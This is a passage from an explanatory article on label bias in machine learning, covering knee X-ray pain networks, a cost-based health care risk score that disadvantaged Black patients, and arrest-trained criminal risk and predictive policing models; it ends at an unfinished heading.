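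Some of these cues are anatomical. Men's and women's knees differ, and men and women may differ in how much beer they drink. Suppose women made up 75% of the people who avoid beer and 45% of those who drink it. By the formula from the chest X-ray section, a rule that used only sex would then have an AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.45)/2 = 0.65. A network can therefore predict a habit that leaves no mark on the knee by correctly identifying something else about the person, such as their sex.

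The researchers do not claim to know which cues the diet networks used. Health Imaging quotes them as saying that a model's ability to learn to detect a variable "merely establishes potential". Likewise, the beer result shows that the pain network could have used a shortcut, but does not prove that it did.

### From prediction to cause

Obermeyer gives the opposing inference in its simplest form in his slides: if pain can be predicted from an image of the knee, then the pain is in the knee, not in the patient's head or ability to cope. But a preference for beer can also be predicted from knee X-rays, and that preference is not in the knee, so the inference doesn't hold.

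Pain was at best slightly easier to predict than diet. If beer drinkers and avoiders were equally numerous, and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 would correspond to an R² of about 0.16, the same as the pain network's. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, but prediction strength clearly doesn't distinguish a plausible cause from an absurd one.

The gap equation from the first section applies here. A network trained on reported pain learns to predict the pain from knee damage plus the average pain from other causes among patients with similar images. If race can be predicted from the image, and Black patients have more pain from stress, the amount added for other causes will differ by race. Changing the label from the grade to reported pain avoids leaving out damage that radiologists overlook, but the predictions will then also include pain from any other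 cause that the image can help predict.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Black and other patients had equally damaged knees and that stress caused the whole 10.6-point gap in pain. A network that recognised both damage and race perfectly would lower its loss by predicting 10.6 points more pain for Black patients. Adjusting for its score would then remove the gap, so the score would "account for" 100% of it even though knee damage caused none of it.

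### Which alternatives the checks exclude

Pierson and colleagues did not rely on Obermeyer's bare inference. They ran several checks for shortcuts based on race, site and other characteristics.

| Check | Result | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust for race, income and education | The score's coefficient falls from 0.94 to 0.83 | The score predicts pain only by recognising these groups | Group recognition supplies part of the score |
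| Compare the score and the grade within six racial, income and education groups | The score predicts pain better in all six | The gain over the grade comes only from recognising race | Recognising race still explains part of the racial gap's reduction |
| Adjust for site, visit, age, sex, body-mass index, injury, smoking, drinking and other characteristics | The coefficient falls from 0.94 to 0.77 | The score merely stands in for these characteristics | Cues that nobody recorded |
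| Train on four sites and test on the fifth | The score accounts for 31% of the racial gap on average, and the grade for 7% | The network only recognises sites | Race and other cues that work at every site |
| Train without Black patients | The score accounts for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade | The result depends entirely on learning that Black patients report more pain | Site, income and other cues |
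| Map the influential parts of the image | The joint has the most influence in a representative image | The prediction for that image rests mainly on a marker at its edge | Anything the network can infer from the joint itself |

The comparison within groups matters because race alone could have produced most of the network's apparent improvement over the grade. Black patients made up 16% of the test set, and the standard deviation of the pain score was 16.2 points. Given these figures, adding a patient's race to the grade would raise R² from 0.10 to about 0.15, almost as high as the network's 0.16. But recognising race cannot help to rank patients of the same race. The network predicted pain better than the grade both among Black patients and among non-Black patients, so it must have detected something else as well.

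That does not show how much of the 43% comes from the knee. In the extreme case above, the network's score would still predict pain within each race, because it also measures damage. It would pass both checks on race at the top of the table, even though all of the gap it accounted for would come from the network recognising race.

The experiment without Black patients is better suited to this problem, because a network that has never trained on a Black patient cannot learn from its labels that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for about 20% of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from a more diverse set of knees, which is plausible if some kinds of damage are more common in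 Black patients. But the networks trained on diverse data could also have learned to use race. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so there is considerably stronger evidence that signs in the knee explain 20% of the gap than that they explain the full 43%.

Even the 20% could include some effect of site, since this network was trained and tested on images from all five sites. The experiment that held out a site rules this out, but its training data included Black patients. Training a network without Black patients or images from the test site would have ruled out both shortcuts.

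The heatmap adds little. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the refried-bean network also came with heatmaps, and calls them spurious.

Patients with worse network scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after adjustment for their pain at the start. Their grades also tended to worsen slightly more, which is some evidence that the score reflects disease in the joint. But in the 22% of observations with MRI scans, which show soft tissue that X-rays miss, radiologists' readings of those scans accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 52%. Either the network found damage that MRI readers also overlook, or part of its score did not come from damage. The first explanation remains possible because the MRI summary was crude, with only ten yes-or-no variables.

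Comparing a person's two knees would be a stronger test. The person, site, machine and date are the same for both knees, so a network trained only to predict the difference in pain between them would gain nothing from recognising any of these. Researchers could then check how much of the racial gap the network's score accounts for. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reviews a related MRI study of people with pain in one knee, which mainly found fluid or inflammation in the joint. That supports a link between visible disease and pain, but it does not measure the racial gap.

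### Later criticism and evidence

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson and colleagues assume the causes lie inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. "Assume" is too strong, given the checks, but Pierson and colleagues do say they could not determine which features of the knee the network used. Until those features are identified, surgeons can't look for them and biologists can't test whether they cause pain.

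Pierson and colleagues also said that their findings needed validation in independent populations. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable archive of 503,261 X-rays from four hospitals, covering 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black. Average knee pain was 4.7 out of 10 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients. The pain records are less precise than the Osteoarthritis Initiative's, because staff sometimes recorded the location only as "lower extremity".

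In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 people from this archive into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had severe pain, about 8 out of 10, but only moderate damage by the grade. Black patients made up 54% of that group and about 30% of each of the others. This confirms in a new population that pain out of proportion to the grade is more common among Black patients. But the researchers did not train a network to predict pain from the images, so they did not test the 43% result or whether the extra pain comes from the knee. The grades also came from a network, and Price and colleagues had not systematically checked its accuracy on these images.

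### What the new score would change for surgery

Doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with higher grades, although the formal guideline requires only visible damage. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that a knee qualifies if it has severe pain and a grade of at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the same number of knees rated as severely diseased.

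| Patients | Knees eligible using grade | Knees eligible using network's score | In severe pain but ineligible using grade | In severe pain but ineligible using network's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 11% | 22% | 51% | 40% |
| Lower income | 10% | 13% | 36% | 34% |
| Without a college degree | 9% | 14% | 38% | 33% |

The change could matter a great deal for patients' treatment. In these data, Black patients' odds of having had knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, and their odds of taking opioids were 2.17 times as high. In the Emory archive, patients with severe pain and moderate damage had knee replacements at a lower rate than patients with the most visible damage, after adjustment for pain, grade, age, sex and race.

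But the doubling of eligibility is not further evidence that the pain comes from the knee, because the rule requires severe pain and the network predicts pain. A network that recognised Black patients and raised their predicted pain would also make more of them eligible. If their pain came from elsewhere, some would have major surgery on a joint that was not causing it.

Pierson and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative and note that no trial has specifically shown that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. A trial could randomly assign surgery or other treatment to consenting patients with severe pain, a low grade and a high network score. It would show whether the operation relieves their pain, even if nobody knew what the network detects.

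## Health care costs used to measure need for care

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who should join. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the software predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they would be.

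Obermeyer also co-wrote the knee study, where it is unclear what the network detected in the images. In the health care study, the model predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do, and the bias came from using costs as the label for need.

### The programme and the score

The study covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had health insurance through contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care, which gave it a reason to prevent expensive emergencies.

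For each patient, the software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw background information on each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

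The aim is to enrol the patients who would benefit most, which depends on how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The developers then used cost as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost is a good measure of need, but not whether the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

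### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The researchers had the patients' later records, so they could check the score against both costs and health. They asked whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the score and Y is the outcome.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
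| Cost in the following year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two groups differ by only 3–4% in cost, so a developer who checked the model against its label would have found almost nothing wrong. But they differ by 26% in health at the threshold for automatic identification.

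Blood pressure and blood sugar measurements were consistent with the count of conditions. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that differences of this size are associated with differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

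### Why equally sick patients had different costs

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more active conditions, 1.90 against 1.20. If each condition adds the same amount to cost, these averages imply about $3,900 per condition. A Black patient would then need nearly half a condition more than a White patient to cost the same. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had a measured average of one more condition than White patients.

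The kinds of spending differed too. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain these differences, but insured people can still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children. Discrimination and distrust of doctors may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

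Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the model still used past costs and procedures. Someone who struggled to get care last year will tend to have low past costs and will probably struggle again next year. These inputs therefore predict the gap between cost and need.

Adding race as an input to a model that predicts cost can widen the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, tested this on artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential ones. They first trained a model to predict cost without race. At the referral threshold, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. When they added race, the difference in cost roughly disappeared and the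 difference in chronic conditions grew. The model could now take into account that Black patients cost less than White patients with otherwise similar records, so it gave Black patients lower scores. A fairness check that used only costs would have counted this as an improvement.

### Three models with different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. They trained all three in the same way, on the same two-thirds of the data and without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers then used the remaining third of the data to calculate what share of all costs and conditions came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

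| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of the top group who were Black and reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%.

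Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as notably similar, which is a little generous. On total costs, 12.1% is about a quarter less than 16.5%, a difference that would matter to a hospital concerned only with costs. But the gain in chronic conditions is larger in relative terms, from 10.5% to 14.8%, or about 40%. The choice of label therefore involves a trade-off, and a developer who reported only accuracy on total cost would not see how much worse the cost model does on chronic conditions.

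### A simulation that answers another question

The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, with the share of Black patients who receive extra help rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the disparity were remedied. The 17.7% is the share of Black patients among those the commercial score automatically identified, the 46.5% comes from a simulation, and neither figure comes from the label experiment.

The simulation compares a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it. If the White patient has fewer chronic conditions, the two swap places. The process repeats until the patients at the margin are equally healthy.

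The simulation should give a higher figure than a new label would, for two reasons. It uses the number of conditions patients actually had, which no model can know in advance. It also only moves Black patients in and White patients out, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gets a place. The 46.5% shows how large the disparity was, but 26.7% is the better guide for a hospital that wants to know what retraining would achieve.

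### How little doctors corrected

Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, so they could have corrected the score. To see whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by four other rules.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
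| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. The evidence is also consistent with no correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.83). The enrolled patients had no more chronic conditions than patients picked at random from those with similar scores would have had.

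As the third row shows, choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions would have made the group 26.9% Black and almost doubled its share of chronic conditions, even with the number of places at each level of the score fixed. This does not prove that the doctors judged badly, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and other administrative rules. The simulations could not include all of these. But a health system should not assume that a doctor's review will make up for a poor label.

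### The case for predicting cost

Cost is an understandable label. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may offer the largest savings. Insurance claims record costs well, whereas no database records need. Cost was also the standard choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used products, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

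According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive treatment, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore care most about avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable cost did better than both. So even a hospital that only wants to save money has reason to choose a different label from the one the industry chose.

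Total cost is still the right label for some purposes. A finance department planning next year's budget needs to know what patients will cost under existing care, including any effects of unequal access.

### What a count of diagnoses misses

Chronic conditions are a better measure of illness than cost, but a condition appears in the records only if someone has diagnosed it. Coots, Linn and colleagues make this point about diabetes in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. A model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease will predict diagnoses rather than disease, and may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. The researchers prefer a label that also uses blood tests given to everyone in a survey.

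The same problem could affect the count of chronic conditions. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true difference in health at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on the count would still select too few Black patients. The direction of the error is uncertain, because Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients but more emergency visits and hospital stays, and any of these can lead to a diagnosis. The blood pressure and blood sugar results are useful here because they don't depend on a recorded diagnosis, although patients still have to be tested.

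A simple count also gives every condition the same weight, so uncomplicated high blood pressure counts as much as heart failure. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific conditions, instead of the same number of conditions, the difference in cost fell from $1,801 to $1,144. More than a third of the original difference therefore reflects which illnesses people had rather than how much the health system spent on the same illnesses. The remaining difference is still large, and the blood sugar results suggest that Black patients' diabetes was more severe at the same score.

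Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Some very sick patients may already get all the help nurses could give, while a less sick patient who keeps missing appointments might benefit a great deal. A health system could learn more about the benefit by offering some places at random to patients with a range of scores and comparing their later health with that of similar patients who got no offer.

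### Testing for label choice bias

Obermeyer and colleagues define label choice bias as the difference between the best possible prediction of what the designers want and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded label. Nobody can observe the best possible prediction, so they propose a test that compares two labels. Train one model on each, take a high-risk group of about the same size from each, and check whether

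P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t),

where R and R′ are the two scores and t is the cut-off. In the label experiment, the two sides were 14.1% and 26.7%, so the models failed the test clearly.

The test shows that the choice of label matters for a group, but not which label is better. It would also detect a difference if someone added a third label that greatly exaggerated illness among Black patients. Coots and colleagues warn more generally against judging a health model by how often it selects each group, because groups can differ in how much they need or would benefit from care. The stronger evidence against the cost label is that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

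*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), bases its audit on that second kind of evidence. An organisation first writes down what the model should predict (the ideal target) and what it does predict (the actual target). It then checks whether people with the same score have the same value of the ideal target, regardless of race. The guide warns that no automated check can replace the first step, because a model can predict the wrong target accurately for every group.

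Finding out what a model actually predicts can take some work. In the guide's example, the head of a population health team says that a model predicts "risk". Only the developer's promotional material explains that "risk" means health care costs over the next year.

The check still needs some measure of the ideal target. Mhasawade and colleagues describe when a recorded label can serve as this measure. If the label is a result of need, as diagnoses and costs are, they call it unbiased when it is unrelated to race among people with equal need. Cost fails this condition if Black patients get less care than White patients with equal need.

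If a label meets the condition, a racial difference in that label at the same score implies a difference in need. The converse requires further assumptions, because a noisy label can hide a real difference in need. Mhasawade and colleagues treat chronic conditions as an unbiased label, but missed diagnoses call that assumption into question. They acknowledge that their approach requires at least one unbiased label, and that it is unclear how to detect a biased label without one.

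### When several labels are defensible

A hospital may decide that total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions all have some merit. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide a way to measure how much the choice then matters to individual patients. They train a separate model for each of K labels, put the predictions on a common scale and combine them into a single score:

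ŷ(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_Kŷ_K(x).

The weights α are zero or positive and add up to 1. Using a single label means giving it a weight of 1. The programme has a fixed number of places, which go to the patients with the highest combined scores.

Suppose there are three patients for one place, and the only predictions are for cost and conditions. The weights on these two predictions decide who gets in.

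| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Patient A gets the place if cost has more than about 57% of the weight, and patient B gets it if cost has less. Patient C never gets it, because C's combined score is always 1.2 and at least one of the others always scores higher. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define multi-target ambiguity as the share of people whose selection depends on the weights. Here that share is two out of three.

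They calculated this for the artificial version of the hospital data and found that nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous. For comparison, they took one label at a time and considered every linear model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Ambiguity peaked at slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. The formula they cite for these lower figures counts only patients whom the best model had selected, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, switching labels changed far more decisions than switching between good models of the same label.

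Other patients get a place however the labels are weighted. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10%, more than half of the places went to the same people under every combination of weights. The hospital can defend those selections without settling which label is best, but to defend the rest, it has to justify its choice of weights.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. These were 5% on total cost, 95% on chronic conditions and zero on avoidable cost. They call the combined score a possible "best of both worlds" solution because it still captured a reasonable share of each outcome. But the score is nearly the same as using chronic conditions alone, and maximising one group's share does not necessarily select the patients with the greatest need.

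The method also takes the list of labels as given. If cost understates Black patients' needs, a patient who gets a place only when cost has a high weight may be benefiting from that bias. A hospital should therefore check each label against independent evidence of health before deciding that the label is defensible.

### What the manufacturer and regulators did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

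This is good evidence that changing the label can work on a large scale without any new fairness technique. However, we should expect some improvement, because the new label included health and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health. The 84% also comes from an experiment, and at the time of the paper the researchers and the manufacturer only hoped to include such improvements in a future version of the product.

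*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, a Star Tribune article from October 2019, identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. That month, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to the company, telling it to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not they were intentional, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

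UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study supports that statement, but the regulators had objected to using cost to decide who needs care. The company also said that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which health systems and doctors could address.

New York later adopted broader guidance on AI in insurance. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, report that the July 2024 guidance covers underwriting and pricing, which determine who gets insurance and what they pay, rather than care management. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* explains that insurers must test for unfair discrimination and look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately.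 A similar rule for care management would have required someone to try other labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

An article from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that regulators can check a model for this problem without seeing the company's code, by comparing the model's scores with the ideal target, which here is need for care. This would also protect trade secrets. But the regulators would need health records for the same patients, and would have to decide which of those records best represents need.

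Some health organisations have audited their own models. The 2021 guide draws on work with dozens of organisations, including health care providers and insurers, and recommends that each list all its models and make a senior person responsible for them. The slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* report bias "almost everywhere we looked" and say that retraining on a less biased target could fix almost all of it. They also say that, commonly, no one knows which models an organisation uses. These are impressions from consulting work rather than a survey, and organisations that ask for an audit may differ from those that don't.

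It is unclear how many health systems have changed their labels since. Coots and colleagues still describe predicting medical expenses as a common way to choose patients, but their source is the 2019 study, so their review is not independent evidence of what health systems were doing in 2025 or 2026. A health system that buys such a score can at least ask the vendor which recorded variable it predicts, then compare the health of Black and White patients just above its own enrolment threshold.

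## Arrests used to measure crime

Police records, like medical records, are incomplete, because they include an offence only if someone reported or discovered it. Risk scores in the American criminal justice system therefore have a label problem much like the one with health care costs. Judges use the scores before trial to help decide whom to detain, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that these tools estimate the chance that police will arrest someone for a new offence within a set time after release. Some tools predict a new conviction instead. Neither label is the same as a new offence, because many crimes never lead to an arrest.

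### Separating offending from policing

Setting wrongful arrests aside,

P(arrest | X) = P(offence | X) × P(arrest | offence, X),

where X stands for a person's recorded features. The first factor is the risk that a judge wants to know. The second depends largely on police, victims and witnesses. A model trained on arrests learns the product, and arrest records alone cannot separate the two factors.

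If the second factor were the same for everyone, the scores would be too low but would still rank people correctly. Suppose instead that it differs between two neighbourhoods with the same offence rate.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents who commit an offence | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those offenders whom police arrest | 25% | 50% |
| Residents whom police arrest | 5% | 10% |

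A model trained on arrests will predict a risk of 5% for people in the first neighbourhood and 10% for people in the second, and these predictions will match held-out arrest data. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, the model has an AUC of 0.59 for arrests but only 0.50 for offences. Passi and Barocas use arrests as their example of a label that is less accurate for some groups than for others.

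Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model does not fully solve the problem, because the number of past arrests, a common input, also depends on policing. In this example, the first neighbourhood has four offences for every arrest, and the second has two.

### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Arrests are especially likely to differ from actual crime for drug offenses, because these seldom have a victim who calls the police. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. The estimate combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

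Drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with population density.

The estimate could be wrong in several ways. It applies national survey answers to local residents, so it would miss any concentration of drug use that demographics don't predict. Some people hide their drug use from surveys, though they have more reason to hide it from the police. Some of the arrests may have been for selling drugs rather than using them. But these errors would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference.

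Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of recent recorded crimes to forecast the next day's crime in each square of a map, so that police can give extra attention to the squares with the highest forecasts. In 2011, it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

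The Oakland study was a simulation and did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, as the news organisation The Markup (2021) notes. Motherboard's *Minority Retort Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing* reports that the city's police turned the technology down. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) describes real predictions from other cities. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the Latino population and twice the low-income population of the city average. This resembles the Oakland result, but it doesn't show that the Haverhill predictions were wrong, because there is no complete record of crime to compare them with.

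PredPol answered its critics by saying that it uses no data on race, which it said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" that other systems raise. But the algorithm also used no data on race in the Oakland simulation, where the locations of past drug crimes in police records were enough to produce the disparity.

### How predictions feed back into the data

The comparison of targeting rates assumes that extra patrols don't change how many crimes the police record. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Targeted places had higher forecasts than other places, and over the year this gap grew more than it had without the extra crimes.

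Suppose police normally record ten crimes a week in an area without a patrol and 12 in an area with one. One week, neither of two areas has a patrol, and by chance police record 11 crimes in the first and ten in the second. They send their only patrol to the area with more recorded crime the week before, so it goes to the first area. Police then record 12 crimes there, and the patrol returns the following week. A difference of one crime can determine where the patrol goes for months, and the new records will seem to justify the choice.

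Acting on this model strengthens the pattern, so testing the forecasts against new police records will not reveal the problem. By contrast, the asthma pattern in the first section would have stopped holding if a hospital had acted on the model.

The 20% is an assumption, and the simulation does not account for any crimes that patrols prevent. The assumption is most plausible for drug crime, which police often discover themselves. For crimes that the public reports, Lum and Isaac acknowledge that differences in reporting may cause more bias than police decisions do.

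### When an extra feature does harm

Developers often give a model every available feature, on the theory that extra information may help and won't do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra features can do harm when the label is biased. Their main example is adding a person's neighbourhood to a model that already uses past arrests.

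Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavier policing makes a new arrest more likely, so a model trained to predict arrests will give that person the higher risk score.

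An earlier version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), gives the equations for a simple model of this situation:

B₀ = βZ + noise, A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise,

B₁ = βZ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise.

Z is the level of policing in the neighbourhood, B is offending and A is arrests. The subscript 0 marks the past and 1 marks the future. All five variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise terms in B₀ and B₁ have a covariance of δ, because people who offended more than others in the past tend to do so again. In the simulation, the researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the effect of neighbourhood on offending. When β is zero, the equations give the following results.

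| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Mean squared error for arrests | Mean squared error for offending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on arrests, without neighbourhood | 0.22 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trained on arrests, with neighbourhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Best possible predictor of offending | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

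Adding neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but its error for offending becomes larger than if it gave everyone the same score. The correlation between its scores and future offending also falls from 0.16 to 0.03, so it ranks people less well. The best predictor of offending gives heavy policing a small negative weight. Tested on arrest data, that predictor would look slightly worse than giving everyone the same score.

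The general result does not depend on these equations. Let Y be the label, Y∗ the intended outcome, Ŷ_X the best prediction of the label from features X, and Ŷ_XZ the best prediction from X and Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error for Y∗ by

E[Var(Y|X)] − E[Var(Y|X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y∗|X)].

The difference between the first two terms measures how much Z improves the prediction of the label, and it is never negative. Z can therefore reduce the error for Y∗ only if, among people with the same X, the new predictions tend to be higher when Y∗ is higher.

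If Z is a single feature with a fixed weight c in the model, the expression becomes

c × (E[Cov(Y, Z|X)] − 2E[Cov(Y∗, Z|X)]).

Adding Z then helps only if its average covariance with the intended outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state that leaving Z out is better if the two covariances have opposite signs or if the one with the intended outcome is zero. This simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, it holds until β reaches about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out remains better until β reaches about 0.38. Between those values, neighbourhood carries correct information about offending, but the model gives it too much weight.

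### Where the result fails

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features can't increase the expected error if the label differs from the intended outcome only by noise that is independent of the features. Adding neighbourhood helps if it predicts offending strongly enough among people with the same arrest record. Someone who wants to predict arrests, such as an official planning how many jail places a county will need, should keep neighbourhood as a feature.

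To apply the result, a developer has to know how neighbourhood relates to offending among people with similar records, and arrest data cannot show this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. Their fuller model used age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, and their simpler model left out the district. The rearrests they used for training were real, but they had to simulate the offences. They set each person's probability of a future offence to

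logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives 43% if ρ is zero. If ρ is −0.5, it gives 31% in a heavily policed district.

The simpler model had the higher AUC for simulated offences when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice of features can therefore matter with realistic arrest data. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, however, so the result does not establish that including neighbourhood would make predictions worse in that county.

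A second test used the artificial patient records from the health care cost study. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and the other with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, however many places the programme had, and it selected more Black patients. This is better evidence that leaving out features can help, although the hospital could also have trained a model to predict chronic conditions directly.

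### Are arrests for violent crime more reliable?

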